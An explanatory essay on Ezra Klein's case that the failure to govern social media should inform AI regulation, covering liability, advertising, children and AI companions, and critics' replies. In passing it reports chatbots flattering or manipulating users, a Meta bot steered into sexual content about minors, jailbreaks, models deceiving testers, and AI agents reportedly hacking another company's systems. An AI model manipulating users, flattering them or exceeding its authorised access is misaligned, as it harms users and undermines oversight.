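# Ezra Klein's lesson from social media for governing AI

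## What Klein says went wrong with social media, and where he compares AI to it

Ezra Klein (born 1984) is an American journalist who writes a column for The New York Times and hosts its podcast The Ezra Klein Show. He co-founded the news site Vox and, with Derek Thompson, wrote *Abundance* (2025), a book about why Democrats fail to build what they promise. He argues that American government let social media companies reshape attention, politics and childhood while bearing little responsibility for the results. Since 2023 he has drawn on that experience to discuss governing artificial intelligence, making his case piecemeal in columns and interviews. Some of his listeners may end up writing the rules for AI. In *Ezra Klein on the Uncertain Politics of A.I.* (2025), an interview for the podcast The Last Invention, he said he had discussed AI with many of the Democrats who might run for president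 in 2028 and found them unsure what to do.

Social media began largely as a way to see friends' posts, but TikTok, Instagram and YouTube now record what each user watches, for how long, and where that user stops or scrolls on. A statistical model uses this record to predict which videos will hold that person longest, and the service shows those first. Each additional minute of watching gives the model more data. Klein calls such services algorithmic media. Most users pay nothing and the money comes from advertisers, so a company earns more the longer its users stay. The industry calls that time and activity engagement.

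The most important law here is Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996 and which shields online services from most lawsuits over what their users post. If somebody defames a neighbor on Facebook, the neighbor can sue the author of the post but generally cannot sue Facebook. The law departed from how earlier media were governed. According to The Yale Review's *Against Abdicating Power to Big Tech*, broadcasters had held licenses that depended on their conduct since the 1930s, and Hollywood policed its own films, but Section 230 gives government no role and leaves the decisions to the companies. The Supreme Court heard two cases centered on the law in February 2023, as net.wars' *A world of lawsuits* (2023) reported, and left it in place.

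### Attention

Klein's fullest account of the damage to attention starts with a lawsuit. In 2020 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, sued Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, for holding an illegal monopoly. The FTC had to define a market that Meta dominated, and it proposed "personal social networking", in which Meta's only rivals were Snapchat and a little-known app named MeWe. Meta answered that it also competes with TikTok and YouTube, since posts from friends take up only 17% of the time people spend on Facebook and 7% of the time they spend on Instagram. A federal court in Washington ruled for Meta in November 2025.

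A month later, in *To beat the algorithm, you need to start paying attention*, Klein accepted Meta's description of the market and found it damning. Meta had responded nimbly to its competitors' short videos, and he wrote that as a result he liked its apps less but was more likely to get drawn into using them. Competition had made the products better at their commercial purpose and worse for the people using them. Klein thought the court was too generous when it wrote that Meta tunes its algorithms to show users the content they most want to see. If Meta wanted to know what that was, it could ask them, since ways for people to shape their own recommendations have long existed. Instead, it shows them whatever its models predict will keep them on its apps.

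Klein bases this on a distinction between what catches our attention and what we would like to give it to. Someone may want to be a person who reads in the evening but be unable to look away from the next clip. A model trained on viewing time has data on the clips they watch but not on their wish to read. Klein thinks the companies make their money from attention that people would rather give to something else, and that people who lose control of their attention also lose some control over what they will care about later. In the Last Invention interview he said more bluntly that algorithmic media are making us collectively stupider.

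If that is right, antitrust law is the wrong tool. It usually aims to let rivals in, and Klein still wants it used in markets such as meatpacking and hospitals, where a few large firms limit competition and raise prices. But some products do more damage as they improve. He mentions vapes that are harder to put down and online gambling firms that spend heavily to find new customers, and asks whether anyone wants AI companies competing to build the most addictive pornbot. On this view, if the FTC had won and split up Meta, more firms would probably have competed for the same hours of users' time.

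The two percentages in Klein's column show that friends are no longer the main business of Meta's apps, which is what Meta wanted to prove, but not that anybody is worse off. Klein bases that claim on his own experience and on a view of what a good life contains, and he is open about the second. His complaint is partly with liberalism, his own political tradition. Liberals hold that government should let people pursue happiness as they see fit so long as they do not harm others. That leaves liberals with little to say when adults freely do something that may harm only themselves, and the companies can reply that they are giving people what they want. The technology critic Max Read had described this line of thought as a modern temperance movement. Klein saw truth in that, and wrote that he cared less about TikTok's effect on our wallets than its effect on our souls.

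### Politics

The political part of the diagnosis comes from an earlier piece, *I Didn't Want It to Be True* (Klein, 2022). It draws on the media theorists Marshall McLuhan and Neil Postman, who held that the common rules of a medium change people more than anything that appears on it. In one of Klein's examples, Fox News and MSNBC differ in ideology but share the speed, urgency and emphasis on conflict of cable news. Klein had been both a host and a guest, and he found that people can do cable news well or badly but always work within its conventions.

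He thought Twitter (now X) worked on its users in the same way. It favors ideas that can travel without context in under 280 characters, and it keeps everyone aware of what everyone else is discussing. Success in a conversation comes to depend on how much response it gets. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who sat on Meta's board, had compared Twitter to a giant X-ray machine that reveals who public figures really are. Klein replied that he saw a mold instead. He said it had shaped media, politics and technology especially strongly, and he did not think it had changed those industries, or him, for the better.

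Klein's main example is Donald Trump's rise, which he does not attribute to social media alone. He describes Trump tweeting his way to the presidency, but also traces Trump's persona to the reality show *The Apprentice* and follows Postman in dating the merger of politics and entertainment to Ronald Reagan's time. He adds that entertainers can lead well, citing Volodymyr Zelensky, who played a president of Ukraine on television before becoming one. The column therefore supports a claim about media in general, with social media as the latest and fastest case. Klein writes as someone who worked in the industries he describes, and he does not try to measure how much of the change Twitter caused.

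In 2022 Klein complained that critics of Silicon Valley focused too much on people and companies and too little on the technologies themselves, and he ended by asking how we want our tools to shape us. That complaint is in some tension with his later writing, which by December 2025 was about what companies should be legally responsible for.

Raw Story's *Trump warned MAGA 'hellsite hothouse' foretells his doom* (2026) reported that Klein returned to the politics of social media in a column of 23 August 2026, arguing that the American right is addicted to the platforms and will suffer for it. He contrasted Trump with Barack Obama, who had thrived on a staid manner. Klein wrote that he had not posted regularly on X for years and thought all such platforms give people a false sense of being informed, but he was uncomfortable calling for all-or-nothing boycotts.

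### Childhood

Klein's argument about children draws on Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University whose book *The Anxious Generation* (2024) blames smartphones and social media for a rise in mental illness among the young. Other researchers dispute his reading of the data. Klein had quoted Haidt in 2022 on teenage girls posting photographs of themselves for strangers to rate. He was struck that Haidt blamed Instagram's design, when most critics would have talked about how people use the app, and that Haidt called the result bad even if many girls enjoy Instagram and are not harmed by it.

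In April 2025 Klein had Haidt on his podcast. At the start of *Our Kids Are the Least Flourishing Generation We Know Of* (2025), Klein explained that he had mostly stayed out of the dispute over the book because he could not settle it. His own view does not depend on the outcome. If somebody proved to him that hours on TikTok make no difference to a child's anxiety at 16 or earnings at 23, he said, that would change his mind about whether children should spend them there by "zero percent." He thinks it is a bad way to live because it encourages self-obsession and the management of a personal brand. Studies finding little measurable harm would therefore weaken Haidt's case much more than Klein's. However, Klein's case will not persuade anyone who does not already share his idea of a flourishing life.

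When Haidt said that "we" had radically changed childhood, Klein corrected him, saying that a few companies had done it. Klein also thought politicians had been having the wrong argument. They were willing to debate whether a Chinese company should own TikTok, but not whether it is good for so many people to spend hours a day training themselves to switch attention so quickly.

Haidt wants the law to protect children and mostly leave adults alone, partly because limits on children are much easier to pass. Klein doubted that this line would hold, because anything society treats as completely fine at 19 will be hard to keep from 17-year-olds. He also thought adults' attention was suffering, including his own. He misses the friction of small obstacles that once stood between people and their temptations, as when a gambler on the West Coast had to drive to Las Vegas. He said he was pressing the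 point partly to be provocative, and he conceded that online age checks could work. By then more than a dozen states had moved to limit phones in schools, and Klein expected the country to have worked out how to handle phones and social media in schools by the time his children, then three and six, reached middle school.

### Where he turns to AI

Klein has taken some part of this history to AI, or come close to doing so, on at least six occasions.

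- 26 February 2023: Klein (2023), in *Is Fear of AI Really Fear of Capitalism?*, warns that if government waits long enough, the winners of the AI boom will have the money and the users to resist regulation.
- July 2023: in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and has a strong interest in AI risk, he says that social media companies escaped almost all liability and that he is not sure AI should work that way.
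- 1 April 2025: in the Haidt episode he says that AI is about to crash into whatever consensus society reaches on children and phones.
- December 2025: near the end of the column on the Meta case, Klein asks whether bills aimed at social media are fighting the last war, now that chatbots are becoming people's friends and counselors.
- 19 December 2025: in the Last Invention interview he gives "the last 15 years of engagement competition" as a reason not to unleash a smarter version on children.
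- 21 April 2026: talking to the New York politician Alex Bores, in an exchange reproduced in New Savanna's *People are beginning to sour on AI (and how!)* (2026), he contrasts the long public optimism about computers and the internet with how fast opinion has turned against AI.

The first of these, which is about advertising, is the clearest warning about delay, but it does not name social media as the precedent. Microsoft had just put a chatbot into its search engine, Bing, and Klein feared that systems with reams of personal data would manipulate users for whichever advertiser paid the most. He worried that politicians who know they are ignorant about technology would take too much of a "wait-and-see approach." He cited air travel and food as markets that government had managed well. He said it had managed others catastrophically but did not name them, though a reader may well think of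 Facebook.

Five months later, Klein compared AI to social media outright, focusing more on law than on timing. He told the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, that social media and the internet had received a "huge carve-out from liability," which had led people to expect that companies would bear almost no responsibility for their digital products. He was evidently describing the effect of Section 230. He pointed out that makers of ordinary consumer goods get no such treatment.

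By 2025 Klein was talking mainly about children and AI companions, chatbots that serve as a friend or partner. In his note introducing the Haidt episode, he wrote that the country was at last finding a reasonable approach to phones, only for it to be "deranged by the question of A.I. and kids." The most urgent remarks about timing in that conversation are Haidt's, but they are easy to misattribute because the full transcript in circulation is machine-made and has no speaker labels. The conservative blog Hot Air (2025) reprinted part of the Times's edited version, which shows that Haidt called 2025 the last year before AI has a big effect on life and said that society had to move quickly. Haidt also said that social media is now too entangled with schools and daily life to pull out easily, while AI is not yet, an idea he credited to the technology critic Tristan Harris.

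When Klein asked Bores why pessimism about AI had set in so fast, Bores gave an answer that sums up the comparison well: "We saw what happened with social media." Bores co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, an early state law on AI, and was running for Congress while a political fund whose large donors included co-founders of OpenAI ran attack ads against him. Klein himself dated the public's turn against technology to around the time of Trump, and mentioned algorithmic feeds and Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that exploited Facebook users' data for political campaigns.

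In October 2026 Klein approached AI in other ways. *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), an episode of The Ezra Klein Show, features Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who argues that AI is similar enough to past revolutionary technologies for society to have a road map. Klein presented this argument as one answer to an open question. *Would I Press the AI Button?* (Fondacaro, 2026) summarizes Klein's 18 October column as being about "gradual disempowerment," in which people make decisions that each look rational but together hand their lives over to systems they no longer understand. Klein had described much the same process on The Last Invention ten months earlier.

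Klein seems never to have said in a single sentence that lawmakers waited too long on social media and must not do so again. He comes closest to the first half of that claim in the December 2025 column, where he writes that the FTC lost because its mission and tools are limited, but that it was at least trying to do something about the platforms' power. He then asks, "Where was everyone else?"

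## What Klein thinks carries over to AI, and what he would do

Between 2023 and 2025, Klein made five claims that together form much of a program for AI based on the failure with social media, though he has not written such a program. The claims concern what is lost by waiting, how AI companies earn money, who pays when AI does harm, what children may use, and how a country gets better at making rules. Some depend on the history of social media much more than others.

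### The cost of waiting

In February 2023, Klein granted that there is some wisdom in hesitating over a technology people do not understand, but warned that the winners would meanwhile gain "the capital and user base to resist any real attempt at regulation."

He did not explain how the money and the users would have this effect, though the effect of the money is easier to understand. Introducing Alex Bores on *Why Are Palantir and OpenAI Scared of Alex Bores?*, an April 2026 episode of The Ezra Klein Show, Klein said he did not want to live in a world where the industry can raise enough money to destroy anyone who might regulate it. He thought that was the purpose of the fund attacking Bores.

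In *Ezra Klein on the Uncertain Politics of A.I.*, the Last Invention interview, Klein said that the more people use AI, the less plausible they find the claim that it will kill everybody. After ChatGPT came out, talk of human extinction surged, and well-known technologists signed a letter asking for a pause. Then people got used to chatbots. Students used them to cheat on homework, and Klein got useful advice on organizing his messy desk by sending ChatGPT a photograph of it. Presumably people also become less willing to support rules that would take away something they rely on.

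In July 2023, Klein told 80,000 Hours that lawmakers were more afraid of slowing innovation, or of choosing the wrong rules, than of AI moving too fast, and that they relied heavily on advice from the people building the systems. He expected legislation to follow a visible failure, such as a death, a huge scam or a breakdown of critical infrastructure. He therefore advised people worried about AI to have detailed proposals ready and to get to know the handful of members of Congress whom the others follow.

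Waiting for a crisis before making rules fits awkwardly with the warning about entrenchment, because the rules will probably come late. A bad enough crisis might overcome the industry's resistance, but Klein did not count on it. He pointed to American gun laws as a sign that little may change when people die a few at a time.

Klein also saw that regulation could entrench the largest companies. If the government required a license to train the most powerful models, Google, Meta and Microsoft would have the lawyers and lobbyists to get one, while smaller rivals might not. He said he had gone back and forth on licensing for this reason. By his reasoning, acting early is not enough, because the wrong early rule could protect the companies it was meant to restrain.

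### Who pays for the chatbot

Klein's worry about advertising grew out of a conversation in which Bing's chatbot told Kevin Roose, a Times reporter, that it was his one true love and that his marriage had gone stale. Klein found this less eerie than others did, because Roose had pushed for something weird and the system had predicted what he wanted and supplied it. It had served Roose but embarrassed Microsoft, and Klein expected Microsoft to fix that. AI researchers call the problem of getting a system to do what people want "alignment," but Klein thought the more pressing problem was which people it would serve.

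Klein thought AI would serve whoever provides the money. These systems are expensive and shareholders get impatient, so the free demonstrations would end and the technology would become whatever it had to be to earn a profit. He therefore feared chatbots that manipulate users for advertisers. He cited Tim Hwang, a former director of an AI ethics program run by Harvard and MIT, who argues that most digital advertising does not work, but Klein was more afraid that it would start to work. A feed can put an advertisement between two videos, but a chatbot can talk to the user about it, and companies were already offering chatbots as friends for lonely people.

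Klein said he would feel better about an assistant he paid for by the month. He did not think the market would reliably choose subscriptions, because ad-funded services might collect so much more training data that their systems would have a built-in advantage. The business model that is worse for society could then win by producing the better product. He later said much the same about Meta's apps.

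According to Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026), OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would soon test advertisements in the free version of ChatGPT. This supports the part of Klein's forecast about where the money would come from, but it does not yet show that the advertisements manipulate anybody.

Subscriptions may also solve less than Klein hoped in 2023. People who are attached to an AI companion keep paying for it, so the company still profits from their attachment. Klein came close to this point in December 2025, when he asked what happens once corporations find it more profitable to have AI friends manipulate what we want, a question that applies with or without advertisers.

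### Liability

The comparison with social media matters most in Klein's argument about liability, the legal responsibility to pay for harm that one's product causes. He told 80,000 Hours how the law treats products that lack the internet's exemption, using a microwave as his example. If he hits somebody with his microwave, the manufacturer owes nothing. If it blows up because the company made it poorly, the manufacturer pays. In a case between these two, his four-year-old pounds on all the buttons at once. No instruction manual recommends this, but any manufacturer can guess that a child will do it and has to make sure the microwave doesn't explode. Makers of ordinary goods are therefore responsible for misuse they should have planned for.

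Klein thought it would be crazy to make OpenAI or Google liable for everything people do with their models. He imagined a law that holds the developer responsible for harm it reasonably should have predicted, prevented or tested for. He would let courts argue about what is reasonable, as they do in many areas of law, rather than try to settle it in advance.

Suppose a lab is about to release a model when its testers find a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets around the model's safeguards. If the lab has no liability, it can release the model anyway and deal with the complaints. Under Klein's standard, the testers' report is also evidence, and a person harmed later could sue and obtain the lab's internal emails. Klein imagined emails in which staff warn that the model is not ready and the leadership replies that the company has to beat Google to market. The lab therefore has a reason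 to fix the problem before release. Skipping the tests would not protect it, because the standard covers what the lab should have predicted as well as what it knew. Klein expected companies to respond by having testers deliberately try to make a system do harm, a practice called red teaming, and to do so thoroughly enough to impress a court.

How much testing a model needs depends on what it can do. In July 2023 Klein said that the companies knew they could not prevent jailbreaks, but that the models were not good enough to do much damage. He had no doubt that releasing them would have been negligent if they had been able to give real help with building a biological weapon.

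The microwave comparison is less helpful when a product causes harm by doing its job well. A chatbot that writes a convincing message for a swindler has not malfunctioned, and neither has a microwave used as a club. But a developer can easily predict that swindlers will want such messages, and the chatbot's particular abilities make the fraud work, whereas a microwave's ability to heat food plays no part in an assault. Klein's standard would leave these cases to the courts. He also left open how to divide responsibility between a lab and a business that buys access to its model, though he doubted that the buyer has much control over the model's behavior.

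Liability was also one of his preferred ways of slowing AI down. He thought a politician could win by demanding that products meet some standard before release, but not by promising to slow the companies. His boldest example of a standard was interpretability, the ability to explain how a model reaches its outputs. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had put explainability into his framework for AI legislation even though people told him it might be impossible. Klein agreed with including it and believed the public would support a requirement strict enough to rule out the major systems of the day. A standard that nobody can meet would amount to a pause, and the companies would surely point that out. Klein admitted that interpretability might be too hard a standard and said there were easier ones.

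### Children and AI companions

Klein is firmest about children. He said in the Last Invention interview that nobody knows how growing up with many artificial companions affects people who have not yet been formed by other human beings, and that we should not experiment on kids to find out. He was especially unwilling to leave the matter to the least responsible companies. As he understood it, one version of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, was an anime woman who took off more clothes the more someone used it. He also cited leaked documents about a Meta chatbot with the persona of the wrestler John Cena that was easy to steer into sexual material about minors.

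Klein's argument, which he took from McLuhan and Postman, would apply to a well-behaved AI companion as much as to a lewd one. He asked how a chatbot's endless patience affects a person's view of less patient friends and relatives. Adults at least remember relationships from before chatbots, but children will have no earlier experience for comparison.

Klein wants companies to verify users' ages. He thinks any AI meant for children under 18 should have to pass stringent accountability measures, and that the public should know much more about how children use it. He did not call for a ban, and he left open whether children should have companion bots at all. He was more lenient toward adults in December than when he spoke with Haidt in April, when he doubted that limits for children alone would hold. In December he said it is fine if adults want to run the experiment on themselves, and that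 government can be paternalistic with children in a way that is very hard with adults.

Rules like these need a definition of a companion. In *the best ai has a personality*, the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, criticizes bills such as the proposed GUARD Act, which would keep minors away from AI companions. It objects that many of the definitions would cover virtually every general-purpose chatbot. Klein's own example shows the difficulty, since the assistant that helped him with his desk was patient and eager to please, the same qualities that worry him in a companion.

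For social media itself, Klein wrote in December 2025 that the outlines of an agenda were coming into focus. Much of it was about protecting children from digital temptation and making companies more responsible, and liable, for what goes wrong. He singled out as promising three bills by Jake Auchincloss, a Democratic congressman from Massachusetts:

- The Deepfake Liability Act would make the platforms' immunity from lawsuits depend on their efforts against cyberstalking and deepfake porn, which uses AI to put real people into fake sexual images.
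- The Education Not Endless Scrolling Act would tax digital advertising revenue above $2.5 billion at 50%. A company with $10 billion of such revenue would owe $3.75 billion.
- The Parents Over Platforms Act would strengthen age verification.

He also mentioned the Kids Off Social Media Act, whose sponsors include the Democrat Brian Schatz and the Republican Ted Cruz. It would bar social media companies from giving accounts to children under 13 and from showing algorithmic recommendations to anyone under 17.

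Of these measures, only the tax directly targets the business model. An AI company that made its money from subscriptions would not owe it. That would give the industry some reason to prefer subscriptions, as Klein does, although he did not make this argument for the tax.

### Starting with hand weights

When the host of The Last Invention asked about human extinction, Klein said he took the possibility seriously but that focusing on it was not the best way to deal with it. He compared regulation to weightlifting. Nobody starts at the gym by trying to set a world record in the deadlift, so "let's just lift some hand weights at the moment." He would start with easier problems, such as children's chatbots. He knew of nobody who seriously believes seven-year-olds should have access to unregulated AI companions. If a society cannot act even on that, he said, it is not helpful to imagine that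 it will work out policy for extinction.

The argument assumes that practice on small problems prepares people for large ones. This is fairly convincing for institutions. In 2023 Klein told 80,000 Hours that government should hire about 300 excellent AI experts at high salaries, and should pay for public research with a good share devoted to safety. Even if such institutions began with other priorities, they could change direction in an emergency, when there would be no time to build them from nothing. The argument is less convincing for knowledge, since checking a teenager's age doesn't teach anyone how to tell whether a powerful model is deceiving its testers. Klein would probably answer that a society needs to practice forming views about how it wants technology to be used, which he said is harder than people think.

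It also assumes there is time to practice. Klein does not expect a fast takeoff, in which AI improves itself so quickly that society cannot respond, and he conceded in 2023 that if one came, policy could do almost nothing.

Although Klein focused on the near term, he also wanted government to test what the most advanced new models can do and to know whether the labs are secure against Chinese spies. He expected AI to make work more dehumanizing even before it causes mass unemployment, with software interviewing applicants and monitoring staff.

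### What he doubts

Klein has raised several objections to his own comparison, including the worry that social media bills address the problems of the last technology rather than those of AI. A law that forbids algorithmic recommendations to teenagers might do nothing about a chatbot that a teenager talks to all evening.

AI could also turn out better than social media. Klein wrote that people might be able to ask a chatbot for what they want and get it. Someone who wants to read more in the evening, for example, could ask for help with that. If the companies allowed it, this would remove much of his objection to algorithmic media. He was less hopeful about teenagers, since what they want from an AI companion may not be something they should have.

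Rivalry with China is another obstacle. Klein said in the Last Invention interview that policymakers describe three goals for AI, "Make it fast, make it safe, make it ours," and that the last always takes priority. In his account, they have decided that AI is only safe if America has it first, so they discard any safety measure that would slow development. He did not expect national security officials to help much, because they tend to think more about dominating other countries than about risks to the public. If he is right, knowing what went wrong with Facebook will not be enough to make lawmakers act sooner.

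Klein also has doubts about a popular remedy, which is to have independent auditors test each model before release. He liked the idea, but after talking to some of the auditors he was far from convinced that anybody understands the models well enough. He worried about what he called "audit-washing," in which a company points to a passed audit as proof that its model is fine. The problem would get worse if models kept learning after release, because people would no longer be using the system that was audited. The immature science of testing also weakens his liability proposal, since a court would depend on it to decide whether a lab had tested reasonably, though the court would at least be judging after the harm had become visible.

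He does not think AI progress will stop, or that it necessarily should. He told the Last Invention that he saw no single correct policy agenda, and that he lets his views change with the situation.

### What AI should be for

In May 2026, Klein wrote in *There's something else we should be worrying about* that the policy debate had been about preventing harm, and that a debate about how AI might benefit the public was strangely absent. New Savanna's *A Public Agenda for AI [Ezra Klein]* (2026) gives the column's original headline in the Times of 31 May as *We Have to Take the Future of A.I. Into Our Own Hands*.

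Klein assumed that AI's benefits would not arrive automatically. His main example was AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts protein structures and earned its designers part of a 2024 Nobel Prize. It was possible only because scientists had spent decades filling the Protein Data Bank, a collection of known structures that the US government began funding in the 1970s. He thought government should pay for more data sets like this and clean up the ones it already has.

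He also wanted the public to have access to computing power. Public universities cannot afford the enormous amounts that Goldman Sachs can, so government might buy some and make it affordable to them. It might also keep at least one model as capable as the best of its time under direct public control. He suggested guaranteed markets for companies, as in Operation Warp Speed, the federal program for Covid vaccines. The government would name a result it wants, such as a drug for a rare disease with too few patients to interest investors, and promise to buy it if somebody succeeds. Citizens might get an AI system that does their taxes with them and guides them through other government services.

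The column does not mention social media, but it changes what one might learn from it. Klein's proposals imply that a government could regulate AI earlier and more strictly than it did social media and still leave companies to decide what the technology is used for. He described the industry as chasing guaranteed revenue from corporate clients, and argued that only public funding could direct it toward public problems. This extends his 2023 question about whom the machines will serve. He had already suggested to 80,000 Hours that government might build models for purposes that have no business model.

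The two halves of the program could conflict. Guaranteed markets and public purchases of computing power would send money to an industry that Klein already thinks is rich enough to threaten legislators, and a government that relies on a company's models may be slower to punish it. A good publicly controlled model would reduce that dependence. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The government has no business in AI*, a reply to Klein from a libertarian think tank, argues that a public model would not be good because government cannot keep pace with cutting-edge technology companies. That objection is much weaker against Klein's proposal for public data sets, since the institute grants that government is pretty good at collecting and distributing data.

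## Critics who reject the comparison

The Competitive Enterprise Institute was responding to Klein, but most critics of the comparison between AI and social media do not mention him. They object to a slogan that became common in Congress and the press after ChatGPT came out, which says the country must not repeat with AI the mistake it made with social media. Klein shares only some of the slogan's assumptions, so some of these arguments apply more strongly to his view than others do.

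### Whether waiting was a mistake

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, rejected the comparison most directly in January 2025. ITIF's *Will AI Regulation “Avoid Past Mistakes” or Just Make Different Ones?* disputes that regulating social media early would have produced a better online world.

ITIF rejects the comparison mainly because Americans do not agree on what a better online world would be. They disagree about whether platforms should take down more harmful posts or fewer. A ban on using personal data for advertising would protect privacy, but people might then have to pay for services that are now free. Keeping children off social media might protect them, but some would lose friends and communities. Even a shared goal might not have been enough. Congress has tried for years to pass a privacy law but still has not agreed on whether individuals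 may sue, whether the law should override state laws, and whether companies must ask permission before collecting data. ITIF doubts that lawmakers who cannot settle these questions now could have settled them 20 years ago, when they knew much less.

ITIF also thinks rules often backfire. It expects more liability to make platforms censor more, and age checks to threaten privacy and free speech. On AI, it fears a "massive" economic loss while the United States competes with China, and delays to better teaching, health care and tools for people with disabilities. It puts no figure on any of these effects, and it does not estimate what a social media law passed in 2004 or 2008 would have cost.

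Other critics defend the hands-off approach as a success. In *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right* (2023), a study for the R Street Institute, Thierer contrasts precautionary regulation, which restricts a new technology until it is proven safe, with "permissionless innovation," which lets people build what they like until somebody shows that it does harm. Thierer credits permissionless innovation for the American internet and recommends it for AI. Juan Londono of the libertarian Cato Institute made a similar argument in the Washington Examiner's *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (2026). Londono argues that no regulator 30 years ago foresaw online shopping on today's scale or the many small businesses that depend on the internet, so strict early rules could have prevented them without anyone noticing the loss. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law review article, rejects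 the idea that fast technological change calls for fast lawmaking and argues that the future "must be preserved from the threat of law."

The best reply is that Congress had already acted in 1996, when it granted the exemption in Section 230 knowing even less about the internet than ITIF's hypothetical lawmakers of 2004. If nobody can foresee what a technology will do, exemptions are as risky as restrictions. Klein's liability standard also doesn't require the country to agree on a better world, because a court would consider one injury after it happened and ask whether the company should have foreseen it. The Institute for Family Studies' *Learning from Section 230* similarly argues that the platforms bore few of the costs of the harm they facilitated, and that Congress now faces an equivalent choice about AI.

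Defenders of Section 230 answer that the exemption did a lot of good. Mike Masnick, who runs the technology blog Techdirt, argues in *Can Section 230 Survive In An AI-Driven World?* that the law protected innovation while letting services filter what users post without requiring them to. He thinks AI needs the same combination, and that many proposed AI rules address problems that do not exist.

Two of ITIF's examples support Klein's argument. One is a law against online sex trafficking, evidently FOSTA, that may have put sex workers in danger. Congress passed FOSTA in 2018, six years after Facebook reached a billion monthly users, so it shows that a late law can be a bad one and doesn't support waiting. The other example is privacy, where ITIF concedes that Congress should have acted years ago, which means that government did too little about the online world in at least one respect.

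Nick Gillespie, in the libertarian magazine Reason in June 2026, draws a different lesson from 2018. That year Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told Congress he was ready to work on reform, and he acknowledged that a company as large as his could cope with new rules more easily than a small one. Gillespie thinks AI regulation will follow the same pattern, with consumers paying for it. Klein had the same worry about licenses for powerful models, so on this point he and his critics differ mainly over whether better rules are possible.

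ITIF had shifted somewhat by August 2026. Its *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) still says that the social media "playbook" does not fit chatbots, but accepts that child suicides and other tragedies show that rules are clearly needed. ITIF wants better parental controls, labels on paid content, protocols for conversations about suicide, and a "child flag" that parents set once on a device and that apps must check before showing age-restricted material. It opposes age checks for all users, bans for minors, and laws against chatbot flattery.

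ITIF's argument about flattery conflicts with Klein's view of attention. ITIF cites a study in *Science* that found users prefer chatbots that flatter them, even when the advice is bad, and concludes that people are most likely to enjoy affirming language. It makes a similar argument about feeds, citing the many people who stayed with Meta's algorithmic version when they could have switched to a chronological one. Klein would say that this confuses what people choose in the moment with what they would want on reflection. His distinction is easier to accept for chatbot advice than for short videos, since hardly anyone who asks for advice wants bad advice.

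Some critics object to liability itself. Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* and Transformer's *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem* argue that lawsuits would harm the people they should protect. Transformer cites a study from the University of California, Los Angeles, in which language models detected signs of suicidal distress that existing methods often miss. A company could use this ability to have its chatbot detect distress early and bring in a trained person. But some users will harm themselves whatever the chatbot does, and a company that expects their families to sue has a reason to avoid the subject. Its chatbot may repeat a crisis line number or end the conversation, and the company may stop investing in detection.

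This is a serious objection to broad liability. Klein's standard is narrower, because it asks what a company reasonably should have done. A company with a good detection system could use it as a defense, while one whose chatbot ended a conversation with a desperate teenager might have no defense. Corporate lawyers might still not trust a jury to see the difference. *We Are Rushing Into the Same Mistakes We Made With Social Media*, published in Jonathan Haidt's newsletter After Babel, adds that lawsuits can force companies to reveal how they designed their products, but move slowly and often suffer setbacks.

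*How Tech Regulatory Approaches Have Changed, and Not for the Better*, from the conservative American Enterprise Institute (AEI), argues that the experience with social media has pushed politicians at every level toward heavier regulation, and that the earlier approach was better. That approach began with simple, essential rules and adjusted them as results came in. It resembles Klein's advice to start with hand weights, though he and AEI would probably disagree about which rules are essential.

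### Nuclear power as the precedent

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, draws on the history of nuclear power instead of social media. *Ezra Klein on the Uncertain Politics of A.I* includes a recording in which he says that nuclear fission could solve the problem of carbon emissions today. He says Richard Nixon proposed in the early 1970s to run the whole country, including its cars, on nuclear power, which would also have ended American involvement in the Middle East, but that the political system blocked it. The host said the lesson was that people let their fear of nuclear weapons decide how they treated nuclear energy, and may now let fear of superhuman AI decide how they treat AI. Andreessen does not mention Klein in the recording. The host paired them because both use the story of nuclear power in their arguments.

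The argument is strong because the harm done by too much caution is hard to see. Most people know about Chernobyl, but few think about the people made ill by smoke from coal plants that reactors could have replaced. If AI could speed up drug discovery, each year of delay would also harm people whom few would notice.

Klein accepts much of this. He thinks governments regulate nuclear energy far too heavily and that the world has lost time and benefits as a result. But he disagrees about the cause. He said governments rarely regulate a frightening technology wisely at the outset, and they clamp down after a disaster. The 2011 Fukushima accident killed very few people, and Japan had strong geopolitical reasons to keep its reactors, yet the accident nearly froze its nuclear program. Frightened people do not compare reactors with coal plants. Klein therefore expects Andreessen to be "a decelerationist"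 in practice, because leaving AI unregulated is the quickest way to get it shut down.

Klein slightly oversimplifies the history. According to another recording in the episode, the rules that made new American reactors almost impossible date to the 1970s, and the Three Mile Island accident did not happen until 1979. Much of the American clampdown therefore seems to have come before the disasters Klein lists. His phrase "nuclear disasters or the fear of them" allows for this, but fear without a disaster is closer to Andreessen's explanation. Japan fits Klein's account better than the United States does.

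The politics of 2026 also bear on the dispute. The Trump administration had proposed a light-touch national framework for AI. Londono reported in the Washington Examiner that within a couple of months, some officials were so alarmed by new models that could find and exploit software flaws that they wanted to regulate AI "like an FDA drug." Public fear grew too. In September, *Making Sense of AI Dread?* (Barrett, 2026) described an ordinary meeting with a congresswoman in suburban New Jersey where neighbors asked about self-improving machines taking over the world. They had read that in July swarms of OpenAI's agents, programs that act on their own, had hacked into another company's systems.

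This looks like the sudden shift from neglect to panic that Klein predicted. But Andreessen would also expect it, because the officials reacted to what the models might do, before any catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl. Londono blames the officials for losing their nerve, while Klein would presumably say that they had no considered policy ready. Klein doubted that AI would face a long pause like nuclear power's, because AI has so many everyday uses.

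Klein also thinks accelerationists exaggerate how much people would lose if AI were delayed. He granted that regulating AI is in real tension with getting its benefits, and he saw no reason AI could not speed up drug discovery or clean energy research. But many problems persist even though people already know how to solve them. The United States knows it needs more transmission lines to carry clean power and still does not build them fast enough. Klein has never heard a good explanation of how AI would remove such obstacles.

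### Feeds and chatbots

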